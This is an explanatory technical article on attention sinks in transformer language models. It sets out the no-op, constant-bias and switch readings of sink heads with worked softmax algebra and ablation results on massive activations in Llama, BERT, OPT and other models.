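# Attention sinks: no-op, constant bias or head switch, and what each reading means for circuit claims

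## What is an attention sink, and what do the three readings claim?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many other tokens, although its content is of little use to them. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Sinks occur in transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. In language models, the sink is usually the first token of the input. That token is often a marker that the software places before every text, so it contains no information about the text that follows.

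Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the pattern back to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and Clark and colleagues described a similar "no-op" in the older model BERT. In programming, a no-op is an instruction that does nothing. The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a model with sliding-window attention performs well only if the window always keeps the first tokens.

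There are three main readings of what an attention head, the component that does the attending, accomplishes when it attends to such a token. On the no-op reading, attending to the sink is a way for the head to do nothing. On the bias reading, the head adds a constant vector that the model needs. On the switch reading, the sink reduces the head's output on some inputs and lets the head work on others. The choice matters for circuit claims, which are claims that a named set of heads and other components, connected in a stated way, carries out some behaviour of the model. All three readings are claims about one short equation, which follows from how a head works.

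### How an attention head works

A transformer maintains a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream at every token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer of the model contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Every head and block computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream, so one that outputs the zero vector leaves the stream unchanged.

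Feed-forward blocks handle one position at a time, so information passes from one token to another only through attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head computes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each available position and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The result is called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights, which another learned matrix maps back to the size of the residual stream. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) folds that last matrix into the values, since the product is what reaches the stream, and it is simplest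 to think of a "value" in the same way.

Language models also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token is therefore the only one available to every query. It can attend only to itself, so its vector passes through the network without any mixing from other tokens, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. If every text opens with the same marker, the marker's value vector in a given head is the same for every prompt.

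The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head cannot give every token a weight near zero. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) calls this inability to abstain a structural gap. Even when a query matches nothing in the text, the head must still place its full weight somewhere.

### The sink pattern in Llama models

Guo and colleagues show where that weight goes in Llama 3.1 8B, using the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", preceded by the model's start marker. In many heads at layer 24, the marker receives a large portion of the weight. On a plot with queries down the side and keys across the top, such a sink appears as a vertical stripe.

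In the same measurements, the marker's value vectors are on average much smaller than those of the other tokens. From layer 1 to layer 30, the norm (length) of its residual stream vector is far larger than at any other position. High sink weight, small value vectors and a very large residual norm usually occur together, and Guo and colleagues report the combination across a range of pretrained models.

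The sink has the longest vector in the residual stream but one of the shortest value vectors. Its length comes from massive activations, a handful of huge entries at fixed dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an entry as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,000 and the median about 0.2. Before a head computes queries, keys and values, the model rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Two or three massive entries account for almost all of that size, so the rest shrink to nearly zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that the rescaled vector is sparse and almost constant. The sink's key is therefore almost constant too, and well separated from the keys of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that this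 key is short, like the value. The sink logit is still high because other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as the sink's key.

Gu and colleagues call a head a sink head if its queries put an average weight of more than 0.3 on the first token, and they call the share of such heads the sink ratio. On natural text, the ratio was 99% in Llama 3 8B (all but about ten of its 1,024 heads), 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in the older GPT-2 XL. Random tokens still gave 91% in Llama 3 8B. One token repeated over and over gave zero, because every position then has the same vector, including the same massive activations, and attention spreads across them. In the far larger Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt went to the start marker.

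Other authors use different criteria. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, label a head a sink head when the marker takes at least 40% of the weight. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, require every query in a chosen set to give the token a weight of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, require the token to have high weight and carry little information, since otherwise the head may be reading something useful.

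An average sink weight of 0.6 can come from a weight of 0.6 at every query, or from weights near 1 at six queries out of ten and near 0 at the other four. Only the second pattern looks like a switch, and the sink ratio cannot distinguish the two.

### One equation for the head's output

Take one head and one query. Let z_s be the logit of the sink token, z_j the logit of any other available token j, and E the sum of exp(z_j) over all those other tokens. The softmax gives the sink the weight

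a = exp(z_s) / (exp(z_s) + E).

It gives token j the weight exp(z_j) / (exp(z_s) + E), which splits into two factors:

exp(z_j) / (exp(z_s) + E) = [E / (exp(z_s) + E)] × [exp(z_j) / E] = (1 − a) × r_j.

The numbers r_j = exp(z_j) / E add up to 1. They are the weights the head would use if someone masked out the sink for this query and changed nothing else. Write v_s for the sink value, and u for the average of the other tokens' values under the weights r_j. Adding up all the contributions gives

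output = a·v_s + (1 − a)·u.

The factor 1 − a has a familiar form. Dividing the top and bottom of E / (exp(z_s) + E) by E turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(z_s − log E)). This is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, evaluated at x = log E − z_s. The quantity log E is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or logsumexp, so

1 − a = σ(logsumexp of the other logits − sink logit).

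The logsumexp acts as a soft maximum. It is never below the largest logit, and it is close to that logit when one stands out. The sigmoid therefore compares the best match in the text with the sink logit, which sets the threshold.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the same factor step by step and call it an implicit gate. They drop the term a·v_s, arguing that the sink value is close to zero. Keeping the term makes the equation exact whatever the size of v_s. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a short proof for a modified softmax, whose denominator has an extra term that belongs to no token and has no value vector. In that design a·v_s is zero, so the output exactly equals ordinary attention times the sigmoid.

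The factor can change sharply. Suppose the sink logit is 5 and three other tokens have logits 0, 1 and 0. Then exp(5) is about 148.4 and E is 1 + 2.72 + 1 = 4.72, so a = 148.4 / 153.1, or about 0.97. The sigmoid form gives the matching value of 1 − a, since log 4.72 is 1.55 and σ(1.55 − 5) is about 0.03. If one of the three tokens instead matches the query, and its logit rises from 1 to 9, E rises to about 8,105 and a falls to about 0.02. The rest of the head goes from 3% of its full strength to 98%, although the sink's logit has not changed.

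| Sink logit | Other logits | Logsumexp of the others | a | 1 − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0, 9, 0 | 9.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.55 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0 for each of 4,096 tokens | 8.32 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Even without a strong match, a can fall if the query aligns less with the sink's key. If the sink logit drops to 0 while the others stay at 0, 1 and 0, the other tokens' share of attention rises to 83%, but u is then a blend of three tokens (with weights 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21) instead of a single match. A long text can also lower a. In a text with 4,096 other tokens, all at logit 0, those tokens together outweigh a sink at logit 5, even though none of them matches the query. A sink therefore needs a higher logit to hold its share in a long text, which fits the finding of Gu and colleagues that the sink ratio tends to fall as inputs get longer.

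The equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any token, not only the sink. For example, the head's output can be written as a part from the word "warm" plus a sigmoid factor times everything else. A sink therefore scales the rest of the head by a sigmoid factor in every softmax head, trained or untrained, so this scaling is no evidence that the model uses the sink as a gate. Evidence has to come from trained models, specifically from the size of v_s, whether later layers depend on v_s, and how much a varies.

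The equation also covers models with more than one sink. In Llama 2 7B, for instance, the first full stop or line break attracts attention along with the first token. Then a is the combined attention weight of the sinks, and v_s is the average of their values, weighted by each sink's share of a.

### The three readings as claims about the equation

On the no-op reading, the sink value v_s is so small that a·v_s makes no difference to the model. When a is close to 1, the second term is also small because of its factor 1 − a, so the head writes almost nothing. Su and colleagues summarise this account as a weight near 1 on the sink tokens combined with a value norm near 0. The sink would let a head that must place its weight somewhere place it on a token whose value has almost no effect.

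The sink's measured value norm is small in many models, but not necessarily negligible. Suppose ordinary values have length 1 and the sink value has length 0.1. When the sink receives a = 0.97 of the attention, it contributes a vector of length 0.097, and all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.03, so most of the head's output comes from the sink. When the head attends almost entirely to other tokens, it writes a vector of length up to 0.98, about ten times as much. The norm alone doesn't show whether a tenth is negligible, because that also depends on what later layers do with it and how many heads in the same layer add vectors in similar directions.

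Under the bias reading, the product a·v_s is nearly the same vector across queries and inputs, and the model needs it. Sun and colleagues, who proposed this reading, compare the vector to the constant b in y = Wx + b. They split the attention output into a sum over the sink tokens and a sum over all other tokens, and observed that the sink tokens' sum hardly varied across positions.

For the sink's contribution to be constant, the sink value must be the same for every input, and the sink weight must be about the same for every query. A fixed start marker always has the same sink value because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. When the first token is an ordinary word, massive activations make the sink value constant by swamping the differences between words. A constant v_s is therefore easy to obtain and is only weak evidence for the bias reading. The reading's more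 demanding claim is that the model needs the constant, so removing it should damage the model, but replacing it with its average should not.

On the switch reading, the sink weight a varies with the input, over a range wide enough to take the term (1 − a)·u from almost nothing to something substantial. In the standard formulation, from Guo and colleagues, a head is dormant on a token when it puts dominant weight on the sink and adds little to the residual stream, and active when it puts dominant weight on relevant tokens in the text and adds substantial value. A head whose sink weight stays at 0.97 for every query on every text is not a switch in this sense, even though its output contains a sigmoid factor like any other head's.

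### Which readings can hold together

The no-op and switch readings are compatible. If v_s is negligible, the output reduces to (1 − a)·u, and a can still vary. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of the model Gemma 7B. Like an if-else statement, it attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Of the value norms they plotted, the marker's was the smallest and the apostrophe's the largest. Fesser and colleagues combine the two readings in their "adaptive" no-op hypothesis, in which a head suppresses its output for some queries and performs useful computation for others.

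Two theoretical results strengthen the link between sinks and near-zero output. Fesser and colleagues prove that a head which concentrates its attention on one token can have an output close to zero only if that token's value vector is small. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ. Then the sink's value vector is no longer than (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). With ε = 0.03, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.08. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a larger sink value. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions they checked in pretrained models, a head outputs zero on some share of the tokens if and only if it is a sink on those tokens.

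Súkeník and colleagues also distinguish two senses in which a head can be "off". In a hard switch, the head writes nothing. In a soft switch, it may still write something but moves no information between tokens, as when each token attends only to itself. A head that puts all its weight on a sink with a constant but sizeable value is comparable to the soft case, because it changes the residual stream without passing on any information about the text.

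The no-op and bias readings contradict each other when they concern the same head's output, because the model cannot depend on the sink's contribution, a·v_s, if it is negligible. Both can be true if they concern different heads or different places in the model. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which the massive activations form a fixed vector in the residual stream at the sink token. The query and key matrices use that vector to attract attention, and the value matrix maps it to almost nothing. The model then needs the vector in the residual stream, because the sink would disappear without it, but the sink still contributes almost nothing to the head's output. An experiment that severely damages the model by deleting massive activations would therefore not refute the no-op reading.

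With the bias reading and the switch reading, compatibility depends on how strictly one takes the word "constant". If a moves between 0.97 and 0.02, then a·v_s shrinks by a factor of about fifty, and a sink value large enough to matter cannot yield the same contribution at every query. In their strict forms the two claims exclude each other. A looser form survives, and rearranging the equation brings it out:

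output = v_s + (1 − a)·(u − v_s).

Here v_s is a default that the head writes whenever nothing in the text matches, and 1 − a controls how far the output departs from that default. At a = 0.97 the head writes the default almost unchanged, and at a = 0.02 it writes almost exactly u. Activation therefore adds the content of the matching tokens and removes the default, so the residual stream changes along u − v_s rather than along u. If the model relies on v_s, its removal is part of the signal.

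The other cases are limits of the rearranged form. It becomes a no-op with a switch when v_s is negligible, and a pure bias when a stays close to 1 on every query, in which case the head carries no information about the text. The form assumes that v_s is the same for every input. But Fesser and colleagues also study sinks that gather information from the input and broadcast it to every position, and these are neither no-ops nor constants. In a causal language model, the first token cannot gather and broadcast information about the text that follows it, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting its vector.

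## Does a head that attends to the sink do nothing?

The no-op reading began with BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so it has no causal mask and every token can attend to every other. Its usual input is two passages, each followed by a separator token, and many heads attend to the separators much as heads in later models attend to the first token.

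### From the separator token to surplus attention

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator tokens. Most segments were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so an even spread would have given the two about 1/64 of the attention.

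In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. This pattern led Clark and colleagues to speculate that attention to the separator is a no-op when the head's function does not apply. They also considered whether the separator might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, it should attend broadly over the passage, but it puts more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other separator.

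*What Does BERT Look At?* also computes the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. By the chain rule, the gradient for a token's weight is the dot product of the token's value vector and the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The product can be small because the value vector is short, or because it points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The test covers only slight changes, so it does not show what would happen if the head stopped attending to the separator altogether.

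A token adds its attention weight times its value vector to a head's output, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared tokens by the norm of that product instead of by weight alone. On 992 Wikipedia sequences, separators contributed little to the output of BERT's heads despite their large weights. The rank correlation between weight and value norm was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the separator's value vector is short in most heads that attend strongly to it.

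Tokens other than sinks can also have short value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found that more frequent words tend to have shorter ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm. Attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common words in general through their value vectors.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave the no-op reading its usual explanation for models that predict the next word. A token's own vector may already contain enough information for the prediction, but softmax still makes the head's attention weights sum to one. The model therefore learns to put the surplus attention on particular tokens, usually the first ones, which the causal mask lets later positions attend to.

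In its main experiment, "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" saved memory by letting Llama 2 13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, which excluded the initial tokens. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, was 5,158. When the model could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. The effect of removing the initial tokens varied between models. With a window of 2,048 tokens, restoring a single initial token lowered perplexity from 460 to 15 in MPT 7B, but only from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon 7B.

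Removing a token from the window removes its key as well as its value, so a perplexity of 5,158 does not refute the claim that the sink does nothing. Without the sink, the head's output changes from a·v_s + (1 − a)·u to u. At a = 0.97, this makes the contribution of the other tokens about 33 times as large, even if v_s is exactly zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator. The experiment shows that the model depends on having a token to absorb surplus attention, but not whether it also depends on the sink's value. The line-break result does not settle this either, since massive activations can give the first token nearly the same value whatever it is.

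### How a no-op could produce outliers

The fullest version of the no-op reading came from research on quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If evenly spaced levels have to reach from 0 to 735, they lie almost 3 apart, and most ordinary entries round to the same few values. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, asked why transformers develop such large entries, or outliers, in the first place. Their hypothesis has four steps:

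1. For some tokens, the best thing a head can add to the residual stream is nothing. It comes close by putting most of its attention on a few common, uninformative tokens whose values training can make small.
2. The other tokens then need weights near zero, which softmax produces only if the sink's logit is far above theirs. Suppose 127 other tokens share the same logit. To leave them 1% of the attention in total, the sink's logit must be 9.4 higher. Leaving them 0.1% takes a gap of 11.8, and every further factor of ten adds 2.3. An exact zero would take an infinite gap.
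3. A normalisation step stands between the previous layer's feed-forward block and the logits, and it shrinks large entries. In BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 entries, no entry can exceed about 28 after normalisation (before a learned rescaling), and it gets near that limit only if it dwarfs all the others. The feed-forward block must therefore produce an extremely large entry.
4. Because softmax never reaches exact zero, the gradient never vanishes completely, and the outliers tend to keep growing as training goes on.

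The growth in step 4 can be slow. Guo and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer model, with the sink value held fixed, the sink logit grows like half the natural logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds only about 1.15 to it.

Bondarenko and colleagues first located the outliers in BERT-base, which they had fine-tuned on a sentence-comparison task. They defined outliers as entries more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and more than 97% of them were at separators, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most outliers belongs to the slice of the vector that head 3 writes. On some inputs, this head put almost all of its attention on those same tokens. Their values were small, so the product of attention and values was small too. On other inputs, the head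 gave part of its attention to ordinary words and updated only some positions.

Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small vision transformer, a model that treats patches of an image as tokens. Most outliers were at uninformative patches, such as those in the background, and a head in the next layer put most of its attention on the same patches. The values there were smaller than elsewhere but not as close to zero as in BERT. They suggest that the model's small size or shorter training may be the reason.

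They also trained BERT, the vision transformer and several sizes of OPT, Meta's family of next-word predictors, and measured how extreme the attention layers' outputs were. Kurtosis, in the table below, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Perplexities can be compared within a row but not between BERT and OPT, because the two have different training tasks.

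| Model | Largest entry | Kurtosis | Result at full precision | Result at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 735 | 3,076 | perplexity 4.49 | perplexity 1,294 |
| OPT 125M | 340 | 1,778 | perplexity 15.84 | perplexity 21.18 |
| OPT 350M | 253 | 2,689 | perplexity 13.19 | perplexity 37.52 |
| OPT 1.3B | 428 | 2,756 | perplexity 12.13 | perplexity 990 |
| Vision transformer (22M) | 359 | 1,018 | accuracy 80.75% | accuracy 69.24% |

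These figures show that the outliers exist and do harm. The maps of BERT and the vision transformer also show that outliers, concentrated attention and small values occur at the same tokens. Neither result shows that the need for a no-op came first. The best evidence that it did comes from Bondarenko and colleagues, who retrained BERT with a softmax that can output exact zeros. BERT's largest entry fell from 735 to about 20, although the same change failed in OPT.

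### How small sink values are in language models

In Llama 3.1 8B, as described above, the start marker's values are much shorter on average than those of other tokens. Guo and colleagues also tracked the values during the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. At layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The values of all tokens shrank at first, and then those of the two sinks fell far below the rest. Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama 3 8B from about the second layer on. Fu and colleagues report first-token value norms near zero in several other models with ordinary softmax attention.

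Most of these figures are averages over many heads, and Guo and colleagues left the most extreme 2% of values out of their Llama plot. A few heads with large sink values could easily go unnoticed in such data. The norms support claims only about the typical head, so a claim about a particular head requires measuring that head.

Fu and colleagues also tested this more directly by setting the first token's value to zero in every head while leaving its key in place. Performance hardly changed in the models they tested. Removing the token from the window, which makes Llama 2 13B break down, takes away both its value and its place in the softmax, whereas this test removes only the value. The result is the strongest evidence for the no-op reading in language models, though a small average loss could hide larger effects on a few kinds of text.

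### How small a no-op's sink value has to be

The bound given earlier, Lemma 1 of Fesser and colleagues, makes "small" precise. It concerns queries on which the sink weight is at least 1 − e and the output is no longer than d. If the longest value vector has length Vmax, the leak from the other tokens, (1 − a)·u, is no longer than e·Vmax. So a·v_s is no longer than d + e·Vmax, and

‖v_s‖ ≤ (d + e·Vmax) / (1 − e).

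With e = 0.05, d = 0.1 and Vmax = 5, the limit is (0.1 + 0.25) / 0.95, or about 0.37, which is roughly 7% of the longest value. If the sink value in such a head has length 1, the head's output on these queries must exceed 0.1, so the head is not a no-op by that standard.

The converse of the lemma is false. A head with a = 0.95 and a sink value of length 0.37 can write a vector of length up to 0.95 × 0.37 + 0.05 × 5 ≈ 0.60, six times the permitted output. Even with a sink value of zero, the leak can reach 0.25. A no-op therefore requires both a small sink value and a sink weight high enough to suppress the leak.

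The limit also leaves room for a sink value that is useful because it isn't zero. If the leak is nearly the same for every query, a small sink value pointing the opposite way can cancel it. Guo and colleagues' simplified model has exactly this solution. In that model, the feed-forward block already predicts the next character for most tokens, and anything the head adds can only disturb the prediction. Write α for the sink logit, set the logits of the M other tokens to 0, and let m be the sum of their values. The loss is lowest when the sink value is

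v_s = c·(1, 1, …, 1) − exp(−α)·m,

where c can be any number. The head's output is (exp(α)·v_s + m) / (exp(α) + M). When v_s is substituted, the two terms in m cancel, and what remains is a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). That vector raises the score of every possible next character equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

The part of the sink value that cancels the leak is tiny when α is large, yet setting it to zero would let the leak through. The part with c can be any length and has no effect. In this model, then, the length of the sink value doesn't indicate its importance. The exact cancellation assumes that the mix of other tokens is the same for every query. In real text the leak varies, and a constant sink value could cancel only its average.

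### Nothing on this query, or nothing at all

"This head does nothing" can mean that its output is negligible on a particular query, or that it is negligible on every query of every input. For example, head 8-10 in BERT mostly attends to the separator when the query is a verb or an adverb, but it attends to the verb when the query is a direct object. Someone who tested it only on verbs and adverbs would conclude that it is useless.

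Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 vectors, using a task with a known correct behaviour. For some queries the right result was the input unchanged, so the head had to add nothing. For the others the right result was zero, so the head had to write the negative of the input. When the head had to add nothing, it put 99.29% of its attention on a token reserved as a possible sink, compared with 1.22% when it had to cancel the input. The sink's value vector had length 0.063, against an average of 7.872 for ordinary value vectors.

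They then intervened on the trained head. Its mean squared error was 0.0187, and setting the sink's value to zero did not change it. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.50, so the attention weight could transmit a large vector. Removing the sink from the softmax and spreading its weight over the other tokens raised the error to 0.14. This head therefore needed the sink but not the sink's value. Results in language models are similar: zeroing the first token's value does little harm, while removing the token can do a lot.

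Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, present apparent evidence against the no-op reading. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text, and measured its accuracy on a test of audio-visual hallucination. Two of the heads had similar average sink weights, 0.755 and 0.776, but removing the first raised the score by 1.36% and removing the second lowered it by 3.91%. Removing a third head, with an average sink weight of 0.877, lowered the score by 2.68%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that a high sink weight does not make a head redundant, and suggest that the sink values have a function of their own.

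The measurements support the conclusion about redundancy but not the suggestion about values, because removing a head also removes everything it takes from other tokens. An average sink weight of 0.776 leaves more than a fifth of the head's attention for the rest of the input, and that share may fall mostly on the few queries where the head is needed. A head that is a no-op on most queries and essential on the rest would give the same result. Testing the sink value requires changing it while leaving the rest of the head alone, as Fu and colleagues did.

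### When a small vector matters

A later layer multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices, so a vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose a later head responds to one direction so strongly that a vector of length 1 along it changes a logit by 20. A vector of length 0.1 in that direction changes the logit by 2, which multiplies the exponential in the softmax by about 7.4. A vector ten times as long, at right angles to that direction, does not change the logit. Value norms cannot distinguish these cases. The gradients that Clark and colleagues computed can, at least for small changes, because the dot product of the gradient and the change depends on direction. In BERT the separators have both short values and small gradients, which is stronger evidence than either measurement alone.

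Yoo and colleagues offer some evidence that the direction of the sink value matters in Qwen2.5-Omni. They turned head outputs at ordinary tokens towards that direction without changing their lengths, and scores on the three parts of the hallucination test rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Later layers evidently respond to the direction, but the gains are small. The experiment also added the direction to long vectors, so it does not show that the short vector the sink normally supplies has any effect.

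Small outputs can also add up across heads. Suppose each of a layer's 32 heads attends to the sink and writes a vector of length 0.1. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, their sum has length 0.1 × √32, or about 0.57. If they all point the same way, it has length 3.2, more than three times what one fully active head with values of length 1 would write. Removing one head at a time would not show this, since each removal changes the sum by only 0.1. If the sink values are the same for every input, the sum is nearly the same vector wherever the heads are dormant together. Each head could then look like a no-op when removed alone, even though the heads together add a constant bias.

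Fu and colleagues' test is also relevant to this possibility, because zeroing the sink's value in every head removes the whole sum. They found a small loss, so the combined contribution matters little to average performance in those models.

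## Do massive activations make the sink a constant bias?

On the bias reading, the sink's contribution to a head's output, a·v_s, is the same for every query and input, and the model depends on it. Sun and colleagues arrived at this reading by overwriting the massive activations in the residual stream and measuring the model's performance, and by separating the sink tokens' part of the attention output from the rest.

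### Where massive activations occur

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur in only two of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533) and at only two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. A text therefore has four massive activations if it contains a full stop or line break, and two if it doesn't. In a short sentence, that is at most four out of about 40,000 entries.

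The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to the feed-forward blocks. An early block adds the huge entries, and a late block cancels them by adding entries of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between usually add a hundred to a thousand times less in those dimensions. Of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, 31,887 acquire massive activations when they come first in the sequence.

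The location of massive activations differs between models. In Llama 2 13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, only at the first token, and from layer 4 onwards. In Mixtral 8x7B, they occur at the first token, at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that models use these tokens because every query can attend to the first token, and because overwriting punctuation loses little meaning.

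Sun and colleagues also measured how much the values vary across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, compared with about 1% in the 13B model. The median activation in the 7B model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its mean.

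The input to later layers probably varies by even less than 5.5%. The normalisation before each attention layer removes any change that scales both massive entries by the same proportion, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that the ratios between massive entries are almost fixed. With the average values above, normalisation turns the two massive entries into about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 into about 0.004.

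### Setting them to zero or to their means

To test whether massive activations matter, Sun and colleagues ran each model up to the layer where these activations first appear, overwrote them, and let the rest of the computation continue. They set the activations to zero in one version and to their means over the 100 sequences in the other. They then measured perplexity on three text collections (WikiText, C4 and PG-19) and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

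| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
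| Llama 2 13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing a handful of numbers leaves the models unable to answer the questions. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized entries and saw no drop in performance. The control is weak because it changes each entry by a few tenths instead of by hundreds or thousands. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed but important biases.

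The mean test supports calling the massive activations "fixed", since it shows that the later layers do not rely on their small differences between texts. It does not show that any head's output is constant. Setting the massive activations to their means barely changes the sink's key and value, and it does not directly change the queries or the other tokens' keys. Each head therefore gives the sink nearly the same weight on each query as before. A weight that moved between 0.97 and 0.02 in the original model still does, and a negligible sink value stays negligible. Perplexity should stay the same under all three readings, so the result cannot distinguish between them.

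*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* makes a similar distinction. It describes massive activations as implicit parameters, which act like fixed weights although they are stored in the residual stream. Attention sinks instead change the output of individual heads depending on the input.

The zero test also removes the sink, which is a different problem. Without the massive entries, normalisation no longer shrinks the first token's other entries. They come out roughly a hundred times larger, and the token's key and value become much more like an ordinary word's.

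In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the source of the massive activations in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds at the start marker. The marker's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, and the share of sink heads, normally 85% to 100% in each layer, fell to zero. They also mention exceptions in which sinks persist after such a deletion.

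A model that used the sink purely as a no-op would therefore also collapse in the zero test, because its heads would write content from the text on queries where they should write nothing. A model that used the sink as a switch could no longer turn its heads off. In Llama 2 7B, the change can affect 960 heads at once, 32 in each of the 30 layers after layer 2. The collapse shows that the model needs the massive activations or something that depends on them, but this need not be a constant vector in the heads' outputs.

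### Massive activations in other models

Sun and colleagues ran these two tests on only two language models, both Llama 2. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated them on 18 models, with and without a start marker. They also calculated separate means for the first token and for later tokens, because massive activations differ greatly in size between the two. The table gives WikiText perplexity with the start marker, before and after zeroing.

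| Effect of zeroing | Models (perplexity before, after) |
|---|---|
| Almost none | GPT-2 (30.42, 30.57); Phi-2 (64.40, 64.30); OPT 6.7B (10.99, 10.99) |
| Small | Gemma 3 12B (5.49, 5.52); Phi-4 (6.08, 6.23); Gemma 3 1B (9.79, 10.21); Falcon 2 11B (4.91, 5.28); Gemma 2 9B (6.38, 7.09) |
| 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon 7B (10.89, 109.65); Gemma 2 2B (8.05, 101.73); Gemma 3 4B (6.88, 172.25) |
| Collapse | Llama 3.2 1B (9.07, 6,249); Llama 2 7B (5.13, 8,977); OLMo 7B (7.14, 15,550); Llama 3.2 3B (7.26, 18,441); Mistral 7B (4.99, 26 million); Gemma 7B (6.40, about 3 × 10²⁴) |

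The eighteenth model, OLMo 2 7B, has no massive activations under Sun and colleagues' definition, and its perplexity of 5.76 is in the same range as the other models its size. A language model can therefore work well without massive activations.

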